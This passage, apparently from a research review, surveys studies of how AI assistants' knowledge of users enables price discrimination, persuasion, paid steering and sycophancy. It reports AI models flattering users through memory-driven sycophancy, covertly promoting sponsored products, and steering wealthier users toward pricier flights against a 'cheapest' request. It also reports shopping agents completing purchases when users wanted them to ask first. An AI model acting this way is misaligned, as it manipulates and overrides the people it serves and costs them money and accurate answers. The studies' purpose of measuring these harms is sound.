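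*DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits what outside apps can infer from an assistant's answers. A meal-planning app, for example, might never be told that a user has diabetes but keep receiving advice that is careful about blood sugar. The system has a fixed public list of ways to answer, including a generic one. It reads the assistant's memory of the user, picks from the list with some randomness and passes only that choice to the model that writes the answer. It also keeps a running total of what its choices could have revealed about each sensitive attribute, and uses the generic option when another choice would push a total over its limit.

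In tests, an observer could guess little better than chance which of two memories had been used to produce a series of answers, and the answers remained useful. The guarantee covers an attribute only if someone has listed it in advance, along with every memory that might hint at it. It also assumes that users can trust the part of the system that reads the memories. If the provider runs that part, the system protects users from the app but not from the provider.

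The limit also means a long-term user eventually gets generic answers. *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) reports that systems which answer questions from private documents use up their privacy allowance quickly. But the early answers may matter most. *LUNAR* (2026) found that strong models gained the most from the first record of a user's behavior and less from each later one.

To protect users from the provider, their device has to add the noise before it sends the data. *Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets users mark each fact in their profile as shared or withheld. Software on the device passes on the shared facts and replaces each withheld one with a category from a public list, choosing at random but favoring categories close to the truth. In one example, a user shared that they were a cultural project manager but withheld their work history. The job title gave away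 much of that history, so one version of the software replaced the title with "Managers" and the work history with the incorrect category "Clerical support workers".

Li and colleagues tested this version on 500 profiles. It kept 89% of the facts that users had agreed to share and revealed at most 35% of the withheld ones. Methods that rewrote the whole profile kept at most 18% of the shared facts when they revealed as few of the withheld ones. But the formal guarantee is often very weak. The project manager's profile used an ε of 64, which would allow an observer's odds to change by a factor of more than 10^27, so the evidence for protection at that setting comes from the tests rather than the guarantee.

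The guarantee also doesn't cover what the provider can infer from the shared facts or the request. Li and colleagues found that an attacker with access to these could still recover many withheld facts, even when the released profile disclosed few of them. The software doesn't alter the request, so a traveler who withholds their income from the profile but asks how to spend a bonus still tells the provider about that income.

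## How knowledge of a user can be turned against that user

In Doval and Skreta's model, a seller that recognizes a keen buyer can hurt them only by charging them more for ink. An assistant can also talk its user into a purchase, and a platform can offer the user a product that it expects them to misjudge. A promise not to learn users' preferences would prevent some of these harms but barely affect others, because several work just as well on a user nobody knows anything about.

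### Merchants that read how an assistant shops

An outside merchant that sets its own prices most closely resembles the ink seller. To overcharge a user, the merchant has to estimate the most that user would pay, and the user can lose the difference between that amount and the ordinary price. The merchant might buy this information from a provider or a tracking company, but it may not need to if the assistant does the shopping.

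In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), one AI agent shopped for wireless headphones and another sold them. The buying agent received one of six customer descriptions, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile, but no dollar figure. The researchers assigned each description a maximum price between $50 and $500. The selling agent offered five models priced from about $50 to $400. After up to four exchanges, a third agent read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay, without seeing the catalog or the assigned maximum.

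The estimates averaged $88 for the student and $510 for the audiophile across 60 conversations per description. In a second version, the buying agent received only a maximum budget and an instruction to keep it secret. The table shows how closely the estimates followed the researchers' figures, including in two further tests that removed possible clues.

| What the buying agent received | What the estimating agent read | Rise in estimate per extra $100 | Average error |
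|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the customer | The whole conversation | $100 | $48 |
| A description without any words about money | The whole conversation | $85 | $58 |
| A description of the customer | The conversation without clues to who the customer was | $93 | $50 |
| A secret budget | The whole conversation | $21 | $92 |

In the third row, another agent had deleted every mention of the customer's job, hobbies, possessions and finances, leaving only how the customer's agent shopped. The student's agent questioned whether a $40 upgrade was worthwhile, while the audiophile's asked about frequency response and didn't object to a $400 price. Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence: an agent asked to represent someone shops as that person would. Deleting old chats wouldn't prevent it, since the merchant needs only the current conversation. Telling the agent to be discreet wouldn't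 prevent it either, because the agent has no particular fact to conceal.

The experiment is weaker evidence about real shoppers. The maximum prices were the researchers' guesses about fictional people, and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played every part. The estimating agent may have done well because it shared the buying agent's assumptions about how audiophiles shop. Only 58% of the estimates in the first row fell within 25% of the target. When all dollar amounts were removed from the conversations, the estimates stayed in the right order but became far too high, averaging $1,390 for the audiophile. A merchant could therefore tell which customers would pay more but would struggle to set an exact price from the conversation alone.

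The agents with secret budgets all shopped in much the same way, which amounts to pooling. The average budget estimate was $222 for customers with $500 to spend and $111 for those with $50. A merchant that priced on these estimates would give the richer customers a bargain and lose the poorer ones, much as a single price did in some of the earlier models.

Alavi and Nozari suggest defenses that also pool customers or break the link to them. An intermediary could turn the description into a generic request, the agent could give a different description in each session, or a service could combine many buyers so that no seller can connect a conversation to a person. Each would make it harder for the agent to find the headphones that suit its customer.

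### Merchants that adapt to assistants in general

Merchants can also respond to assistants without knowing anything about an individual user. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six rental companies. The companies advertised cars for about $70 a day, less than the $80 each rental cost them, and made up the difference with fees. They charged up to $15 for refueling and up to $12 for an extra that they selected by default and that renters could cancel online. Half the renters then received an assistant that could cancel the extra for them.

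The assistants saved their users an average of $13.70 a day when the rental companies couldn't change their terms. When the companies could, they raised the daily rate by about $4.40 and cut the fees, and the saving fell to $8.70. About $3.70 of that had nothing to do with fees, but came from the fact that some renters without an assistant never got around to booking a car and had to spend $120 on taxis.

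No company could see who had an assistant. Each saw its fee income fall and changed its prices for everybody. The users lost over a third of their savings as a result, and a promise to keep their data private wouldn't have helped them.

Renters without assistants seemed more at risk because they would face the higher daily rate and might still pay the fees. A simpler model without language models predicted that they would pay $3.60 more a day. In the full simulation, the increase was $0.38, which is within the margin of error. In other versions of the market that Huang and Xiao ran, renters without assistants tended to lose money where companies had relied heavily on fees and save money where they hadn't, but most of these differences were too uncertain to be strong evidence.

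The size of the savings may not carry over to real renters. Simulated renters read the rental terms on 83% of days, whereas a field study that Huang and Xiao cite found that at most 1% of shoppers opened a software license. A company can also counter assistants more directly than by changing prices. When the company required a phone call to cancel the extra, the share of rentals on which assistants canceled it in time fell from 97% to 13%.

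### What personal data adds to persuasion

An assistant can also change what its user believes or wants. To do this, the provider, or a company that pays it, has to know which arguments will work. The user loses if they act on a view they would otherwise have rejected. Knowing the user should make persuasion easier, but experimental results differ widely on how much.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

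GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side by 81.2%. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites this number as the benefit of personalization, but it compares GPT-4 with human opponents who had no personal data. It therefore combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% over the same human opponents. The contribution of the data is the ratio of the two:

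1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487

This is an increase of about 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The original article called the difference statistically significant. In their September 2026 *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error and withdrew that conclusion.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In other versions, the researchers also used nine facts about the participant, such as age and party affiliation, to train the model or select its replies. Using personal data increased the models' persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and none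 of the methods added more than 1 point.

Other changes increased persuasion more. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence, rather than simply to be persuasive, raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so users could be worse off even if the model knew nothing about them.

The two teams' estimates are closer than 48.7% and 0.43 points suggest, because odds make a modest advantage look large. If two debaters are evenly matched, each is more persuasive half the time, ignoring ties. Raising one debater's odds by 48.7% increases its share to about 60%, with a confidence interval of 49% to 69%. Only 150 people debated GPT-4 when it had their data and 150 when it didn't, so the results are compatible with a large benefit or none. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to put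 the average benefit between 0.22 and 0.64 points.

The debate format may also have made personal data more useful. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, while Hackenburg and colleagues' models could present many facts over several exchanges. A model with room for only one argument may benefit more from knowing which argument suits the listener. Neither team tested this explanation.

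In both experiments, models without personal data could still read what the participant wrote to them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model, and some of that advantage may come from responding to the person. The experiments therefore measure only how much a profile adds to what a model can already learn about someone by talking to them.

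There is little other evidence on this question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalized a language model's arguments. An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no benefit from tailoring GPT-4's messages to their readers. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) cautioned that this result might be a lower bound on the benefit of tailoring, since they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

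### Recommendations that someone has paid for

Knowing a person's age may not help much in an argument about school uniforms, but knowing which novels they like should help more in selling them a book. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling the participants. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

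The last column in the table shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually promoted, averaged across participants. People who noticed no promotion count as zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
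| Chat in which the model tried to persuade them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat in which the model tried to persuade them unnoticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chance would give about 20%, so placing books first had very little effect. Instructing the models to persuade had a larger effect. They wrote longer and more enthusiastic descriptions of the sponsored books, added caveats to the others, and personalized their pitches for sponsored books much more often.

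Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model personalized its pitch. The link was stronger when the model raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly, neither of which required knowledge of the participant. But the models decided when to use each tactic, so some of these links may reflect differences between the participants.

In the experiment, people's choices changed a lot, but they lost little. The researchers offered everyone $1 in place of the book they had chosen. About a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After participants learned which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had faced persuasion. The catalog came from lists of readers' favorites and no book cost more than $10, so a randomly sponsored book was unlikely to be a terrible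 choice. The same technique could cost someone far more if the assistant were recommending a loan.

The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so the results come from promoting books that often didn't suit the reader. Salvi and colleagues point out that a real advertiser could match products to people and might persuade even more of them. Personal data could also make such promotion less harmful, because users would see products closer to what they wanted.

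When an assistant shops by itself, a marketplace can steer the assistant instead of the user. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in nine simulated marketplaces, using shopping tasks that each had a single best answer. The agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in neutral marketplaces, but only 17.3% when the marketplaces used eight common sales tactics, such as sponsored listings and fees that appeared late. The marketplaces promoted randomly chosen products and had no profile of the user.

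More reasoning helped the model GPT-5.6 Sol resist the tactics on general shopping tasks, where it bought the best product 52% of the time with little reasoning and 90% with a lot. But in a catalog of 2,112 products, it never bought the best one in 50 attempts, even with a lot of reasoning, because it always stopped on the first of 88 pages of results. Without the tactics, it had bought the best one 90% of the time. Li and colleagues then raised the success rate from zero to 80% with a defense that doesn't require anyone to know less about the user: the agent had to pin down the user's goal before browsing and verify its choice before paying.

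### Products that users will misjudge

A merchant or assistant can exploit a user's mistakes as well as what the user wants or can afford. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers a user one product at a time. The user learns slowly how good each product is, and some products, which the economists call *glossy*, seem better than they are for a while. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, by the same economists, explains that a platform can learn which products are glossy from the experiences of similar users, and can therefore predict a mistake that a new user hasn't yet made.

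A simplified example shows when this hurts the user. Suppose a platform can recommend one of two language courses, each costing $10 a month. A course is worth $20 a month to people who learn from it and nothing to everyone else. The plain course works for 60% of people, and the rest realize within a month that they aren't learning and cancel. The glossy course, full of games and badges, works for 30%. The platform knows this from earlier users, but a new user can't tell the courses apart.

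The plain course earns the platform an average of $76 per user over a year. If users take two months to see through the glossy course, it earns $50, so the platform recommends the plain one and its knowledge of the user helps the user. If they take six months, the glossy course earns $78, so the platform recommends it instead.

| User's average surplus over a year | Users see through the glossy course after two months | Users see through it after six months |
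|---|---|---|
| Platform recommends a course at random | $45 | $31 |
| Platform recommends the more profitable course | $68 | −$6 |

In the second case, the platform earns only $2 more than it would from the plain course, while the average user is $74 worse off. This matches Acemoglu and colleagues' main result, that the platform's knowledge benefits users when glossiness is short-lived and hurts them when it lasts.

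Price discrimination works differently because the buyer's judgment is sound. If a buyer would pay $60 for a printer because it is worth $60 to them, a seller that knows this can take the whole surplus but can't leave them worse off than if they had bought nothing, as can happen to the language student. A buyer who expects to be charged more for ink can also demand a discount in advance, but the student can't ask for compensation for a mistake they don't expect to make.

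Acemoglu and colleagues also find that a platform can manipulate users more when it has more products to offer. If each product independently has a 10% chance of being glossy for a long time, a platform with two products has a 19% chance of having at least one to push, and a platform with 20 has an 88% chance. Offering fewer products could therefore protect users, as in Doval and Skreta's model, but for a different reason. The platform would learn just as much about its users but have fewer bad products to exploit.

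An assistant that recommends other companies' products can choose from a very large number of them. It could also shorten the time that a product seems better than it is, for example by telling a student after a month of a course how little they had learned. A provider that earned a commission on the course would have less reason to design the assistant to do this.

### Which harms depend on knowing the individual

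A promise not to learn about a user can prevent only harms that require knowledge of that user. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) describes one such harm. If a user contests a decision such as a canceled subscription, the provider can quote old conversations that the user no longer remembers and has no record of. Dorri and Zwick offer this as a hypothetical, without data. Deleting the conversations or giving the user an equally good record would remove the provider's advantage.

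Most of the other harms depend less on information about the individual.

| | Who acts | What they must know | What the user can lose | Does it require knowledge of this user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized price | Merchant | How much the user would pay | Most of the gain from buying | Yes, but the agent's shopping behavior may reveal it |
| New prices for everyone | Merchants | How often customers avoid fees | Part of what the assistant saved them | No |
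| Persuasion | Provider or whoever pays it | Which arguments work | An opinion or choice they would have kept | Mostly no, though a profile may add a little |
| Paid recommendation | Provider or whoever pays it | Which product pays a commission | A better or cheaper product | No |
| Steering the agent | Marketplace | How agents search and compare | A better or cheaper product | No |
| Glossy product | Platform | What similar users misjudged | More than the product is worth to them | No |
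| Old chats in a dispute | Provider | What the user said earlier | The dispute | Yes |

The glossy product is the hardest case for a privacy promise. The student could keep everything about themselves secret and still receive the wrong course, because the platform learned about the course from other people. Prices can also depend on other people's data. In Lin and colleagues' model, the seller uses a friend's purchase to set a buyer's price. But when that seller deals with several connected buyers in turn, learning what the earlier ones like doesn't necessarily help it judge the later ones.

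A provider's ignorance can still protect users from some tactics that aren't personalized, because these may be profitable only if the provider knows whom to use them on. Suppose a high-pressure sales pitch works on one user in ten and earns $10 each time, but annoys everyone else enough to cost the provider $2 per person in lost business. Using the pitch on everyone would lose the provider an average of 80 cents per user, so a provider that couldn't tell which users would give in would be better off dropping it. If the provider did know, it could use the pitch only on those users and earn an average of $1 across all users.

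The persuasion experiments can't detect this benefit of ignorance, because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of persuasion each person faced. The benefit disappears if users rarely notice the tactic. In the book experiment, only 22% of people noticed any promotion when the model was openly trying to persuade them, and 15% noticed when it was trying to hide the promotion. If so few users object, a provider can profit from promoting sponsored products to everyone, whether or not it knows who they are.

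## Whether withholding information from an assistant reduces the harm

The agent in the Chicago case recommended a $601 seat after reading three emails about the traveler's money. How much it would help to withhold such emails depends on what else the agent can see and on what the model has already learned from other people.

Priyanshu and colleagues tested this remedy in about 325,000 runs, one of which is the Chicago case. They varied what 13 models could find out about a user and recorded what the models recommended.

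### Measuring the gap between richer and poorer users

The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex. Each user has one of two levels for each of five attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighborhood. Every combination appears once, so 16 users are rich, 16 are poor, and each rich user has a poor counterpart with the same other four attributes.

For each user, an agent searched a fixed list of 200 options and recommended five. The three lists covered flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), health insurance plans ($85 to $1,350 a month), and computer science PhD programs (from paying the student $20,000 a year to costing $61,000). The agent could look up the user's attributes or read their inbox, but didn't have to.

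The researchers measured steering with a simple difference:

gap = average price recommended to rich users − average price recommended to poor users

The table shows the gaps when agents could look up all five attributes, and the flight gap when they couldn't look up finances. A dash means the model invented options too often for the result to be reliable.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | PhD programs, per year | Flights, finances hidden |
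|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 | $4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – | $17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 | $1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | – | – | −$4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 | −$2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 | $10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 | −$5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | – | – | $8 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 | −$11 |
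| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 | −$1 |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $2,647 | $9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 | $6 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 | −$2 |

The last column shows roughly how much the figures vary by chance. With finances hidden, the agent gets the same information about a rich user and their poor counterpart, so any gap between them is due to chance. These gaps were as large as $17. The flight gaps for GPT-5-nano and Qwen3.5-2B are no larger than that, but the other 11 are far larger.

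When the agent had the user's profile, it recommended flights that cost an average of $85 more to rich users and $51 less to poor users than when it knew nothing about them. Withholding the profile would therefore give poor users more expensive recommendations, much as a single price hurt less keen buyers in some of the earlier models. For insurance, having the profile raised the cost of the plans recommended to rich users by $172 a month, but lowered it for poor users by only $14.

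The experiment involved no real users, tested only two levels of wealth, and included only one request per run. It also doesn't show that rich users were worse off, since they may prefer a better seat or a lower deductible.

### When the user asks for the cheapest flight

That defense is much weaker if the user has asked for the cheapest flight. In this test, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. About 50 of the 200 flights cost less than $200, so the model could have recommended five of those. The models' answers to rich users rarely mentioned weighing price against anything else.

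GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did much better, with gaps of $21 and $20, which may be mostly chance. The clearest evidence that an agent acted against its user's wishes therefore comes from one model. The figures are averages over five recommendations, so they don't show how often a rich user's list included the cheapest fare.

Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" based on its estimate of what the user can comfortably afford. A price limit leaves less room for interpretation. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

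Part of this improvement is arithmetic, because if every recommendation costs between $91 and $200, the averages for two users can differ by at most $109. A cap works without hiding anything from the agent, but the user needs to know what a low fare is. A traveler who guessed $400 for the cap would allow a gap of up to $309.

The models steered users without being told to, and nobody earned a commission from it. A provider could therefore promise never to use personal data against its users, and its staff could keep that promise, while its assistant still showed rich travelers more expensive flights. The promise would protect those travelers only if it covered the assistant's recommendations.

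### Hiding one clue when others remain

Hiding finances closed the flight gap in every model, and it brought the insurance gap to within $14 of zero in every model with reliable results. The design of the experiment guaranteed this, so it isn't strong evidence for withholding information. Among the 32 users, wealth was unrelated to employment or neighborhood, so half the rich users were hourly or entry-level workers. The information the agent still had therefore couldn't help it tell rich users from poor ones.

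Hiding employment instead widened the flight gap for 12 of the 13 models and the insurance gap for 10 of the 11 with reliable results. Priyanshu and colleagues highlight GPT-5.5, whose insurance gap grew by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. Elsewhere they say that hiding either employment or neighborhood raised the gap to $151. Their full results show $171 with employment hidden and $131 with neighborhood hidden, so $171 is correct and the 40% increase applies only to hiding employment.

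They attribute the increase to the models putting more weight on the financial information that remained. As a simplified example, suppose an agent guesses a user's wealth from two clues, their finances and their job. It recommends flights that cost $200 more if both clues point to wealth, $100 more if they disagree, and nothing extra if both point to poverty. If it can see only one clue, that clue alone determines whether the flights cost $200 more or nothing extra.

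| Gap between rich and poor users | Agent sees both clues | Job hidden | Finances hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of rich users and half of poor users are executives | $100 | $200 | $0 |
| 80% of rich users and 20% of poor users are executives | $160 | $200 | $120 |

The first row works like the experiment. Hiding the job doubles the gap between rich and poor, but this makes the restriction look worse than it is. The agent also stops treating executives differently from hourly workers with the same finances, and the gap doesn't measure that improvement.

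The second row is closer to real life, where people with good jobs tend to have more money. In that row, hiding finances reduces the gap by only a quarter, because the assistant can infer much of the same information from the user's job. Real users would probably get less protection from hiding their finances than the 32 invented users did. To close the gap completely, they would have to hide everything related to wealth, including clues in the request itself.

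### A few emails or the whole inbox

In other runs, the agent had to work out the user's situation from an inbox of ten emails, two about each attribute. The subject lines were the same for every user. The tax email mentioned $847,000 in capital gains for a rich user and $31,400 in wages for a poor one. The researchers limited how many emails the agent could open, with these results for flights.

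| Emails the agent could open | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$2 | −$1 | $1 |
| 2 | $248 | $175 | $68 |
| 4 | $122 | $129 | $53 |
| 6 | $111 | $112 | $37 |
| 8 | $67 | $83 | $17 |
| All 10 | $59 | $91 | $23 |

Limiting the agent to two emails was worse than setting no limit because the agent chose which two to open. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails in 97% of runs with this limit. When it could read more, the other emails weakened the influence of the financial ones.

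In a real inbox, additional emails may not dilute the agent's first impression of the user. The invented users' attributes were unrelated, so a user with large capital gains had about an even chance of also having an email about avoiding eviction. A real rich person's other emails would usually support the first impression, so giving the agent the whole inbox could be worse than giving it two emails.

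Limiting the agent by topic, such as letting it open only emails from airlines, would protect users better than limiting how many items it can open. GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models looked up the user's finances in every run where they had the full profile, including when the user had only asked for a flight.

### What other people reveal about a silent user

Alex was new to all 13 models, so their associations with wealth presumably came from other people's writing. A user who says very little can still be predictable if enough similar people have said more.

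*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models this problem with a platform that wants to estimate each user's type, where different users' types are correlated. The paper defines *leaked information* about a user as the reduction in the average squared error of the platform's estimate of that user's type once it has seen the data, including data from other people.

Suppose each user's data consists of their type plus an equal amount of random noise. If nobody else shares, a user's own data removes half of the platform's uncertainty about them. If the user stays silent but one other person shares, that person's data removes a fraction ρ²/2 of the platform's uncertainty about the user, where ρ is the correlation between their types. The table extends this to more people, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two people's types.

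| Other people who share | Uncertainty removed about a silent user | Further uncertainty removed if that user shares too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 13% | 41% |
| 10 | 38% | 23% |
| 100 | 49% | 17% |

When 100 others share their data, the platform knows almost as much about the silent user as it would have learned from that user's data alone. Staying silent then protects the user only a third as much as it would if everyone else were silent, so the user has less reason to do it. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this lowers the price a platform must pay for data. If two users are almost identical, the platform can buy both users' data for almost nothing, even if one of them values privacy highly. Competition between platforms doesn't fix the problem and can make it worse.

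The calculation assumes that the platform knows how similar its users are. An assistant that knew nothing about a traveler could only treat them like the average person. But even the wording of a request can suggest which others the traveler resembles.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that an intermediary process each person's data before the platform sees it, removing whatever helps predict information about other people. This would protect users who share nothing, but not those who share. The method would be hard to apply to conversations used for training, because a language model learns from the patterns shared across people.

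Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) models a company that buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer. If the consumers look alike beforehand, the company prefers to make the data anonymous. The producer can still learn how much people in general will pay and adjust the price for everyone. The company also pays less for the data, because it has to compensate each person only for the harm their own record adds, and one anonymous record among many adds very little.

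Other people's data can also help a user. In the same model, consumers aren't sure how much they will like a product, and they learn from what similar people thought of it. If the producer can adjust a product's style as well as its price, the company passes on details about individual taste but only aggregate information about willingness to pay. Consumers then get personalized recommendations without personalized prices.

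Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, gives an example of someone who loses from a sale she had no part in. An insurer sells a policy that is worth either $300 or $100 to each customer. It charges $100 unless it thinks the chance of the higher value is more than one in three. It puts the chance at 31% for one woman, so she pays $100. If a retailer she has never dealt with tells the insurer that a similar customer is a keen shopper, the insurer raises its estimate for her to 37.5% and charges her $300.

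The retailer passes on this news a quarter of the time, which reduces the woman's expected surplus from $62.50 to $43.75. Other people gain from the same arrangement. Someone the insurer would have charged $300 may pay only $100 if the record makes people like them look less keen.

Sun finds that, in this model, letting each customer veto the use of other people's records to set that customer's price is better than either a ban on sharing or a free market. People whom the data would hurt can refuse, while the others keep the benefit. An insurer could perhaps list the records behind a quote, but an assistant's provider would struggle to, because a language model's recommendation reflects text from a vast number of people.

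### Switching memory off

For most users, the simplest way to withhold information from an assistant is to turn off its memory. The 2025 and 2026 tests of this measured *sycophancy* (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy), not purchases. The nearest evidence on steering comes from runs in which Priyanshu and colleagues put the whole profile into the model's instructions, as some memory features do. In those runs, the flight gap was $249 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $136 for Claude Opus 4.8.

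In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that called for an objective answer, along with memories of the user's beliefs or identity. The median model biased its answer toward those beliefs or that identity in about 98% of cases. When the researchers withheld the memories from five of the models, the average rate of biased answers fell to about 30%.

These percentages are far higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a failure if any one of three answers was sycophantic. The model that judged the answers could see the memories even when the answering model couldn't, so some of the remaining 30% may be coincidental agreement. The drop is still large enough to suggest that memory caused much of the sycophancy in these cases.

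Tests with real histories found smaller effects that varied between models. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 students. They asked five models about personal conflicts adapted from Reddit, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

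| Model | Sycophantic answers without any history | Estimated change with the full conversations | Estimated change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The fifth model, Llama 4 Scout, became more sycophantic when given the full conversations but not when given a memory profile. Long conversations that had nothing to do with the user also made it more sycophantic, so knowledge of the user isn't the only cause.

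For three of these models, a short profile did more harm than the much longer conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize that accompanied the profile may matter more than the information the model has. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) points to information missing from the notes as another cause.

In one test, an invented user expressed a mistaken view in one conversation, and the model later answered a question on the same subject. When given the full earlier conversation, GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's mistaken one in 5.7% of moral questions. When given notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system, it did so in 41.2%. The notes often kept the user's opinion but dropped the assistant's explanation of why it was wrong. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) also found that memory systems often made models more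 sycophantic than the full dialogue did, even when they improved accuracy.

A provider that keeps only brief notes may therefore protect privacy better and still give worse answers. But Bensal and colleagues also found that notes of correct opinions fixed 72% to 87% of models' initial wrong answers to moral questions, so switching memory off removes this benefit along with the harm.

### What users lose without memory

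Pulipaka and colleagues also measured how often models failed to use a memory that would have helped, such as a dietary restriction when the user asks for a restaurant. They tried two filters that pass on only some memories. One drops memories that aren't similar enough in meaning to the request, and the other uses a separate model to choose which memories to pass on.

| Memories the assistant receives | Brings in irrelevant memories | Sycophantic because of a memory | Fails to use a helpful memory |
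|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 88% | 20% |
| Only those very similar to the request | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Those chosen by another model | 31% | Nearly unchanged | 27% |

The strict filter reduced sycophancy mainly by making memory almost useless. The model that chose memories kept most of the benefit of memory but did not reduce sycophancy. A user's firm opinion on a subject is relevant to a question about that subject, so a filter based on relevance will tend to let it through.

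How much people would miss their assistant's memory depends on what they use the assistant for. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an assistant about relationships once a day for five days. Some assistants had access to the earlier sessions, some had the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and some had no information about the person. Changes in how competent and useful people found the assistant depended more on repeated use than on personalization. But each day had a different assigned topic, so memory may have helped less than it would in a long project.

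Many people who turn to a chatbot for emotional support value its memory. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 114 participants valued continuity between conversations, and one liked not having to "start from scratch each time". But participants also said that memory made them feel less protected.

### Limits on what an assistant does with information

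Instead of withholding information, a provider could limit how its assistant uses it, as a user does by setting a price cap. The flight experiment suggests that access doesn't have to lead to steering. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of runs and had a flight gap of $13, while Qwen3.5-9B looked them up in 95% and had a gap of $138. GPT-5-nano may be worse at connecting finances with flights, so this doesn't prove that a capable model would ignore what it had read.

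Instructions can partly limit how an assistant uses what it remembers about a user. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to write instructions for five models to use memories that bear directly on the request but never treat the user's opinions as facts. These instructions gave a better balance between limiting sycophancy and staying useful than telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the other three models remained highly sycophantic.

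Limits on how an assistant uses information matter most when it can spend the user's money. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) cite a survey in which 74% of people would delegate routine shopping tasks to an agent, but only about 10% would let it complete a purchase. They tested 16 models on clothes and hotel bookings that suited the customer but might have another problem, such as missing information or a no-returns policy. Fifteen people playing the customer decided whether the agent should buy, ask first or not buy.

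The models often bought when these people wanted them to ask or stop. Some did so even after reporting that important information was missing. The test may have encouraged this, because the instructions said the customer didn't want to hear from the agent unless necessary.

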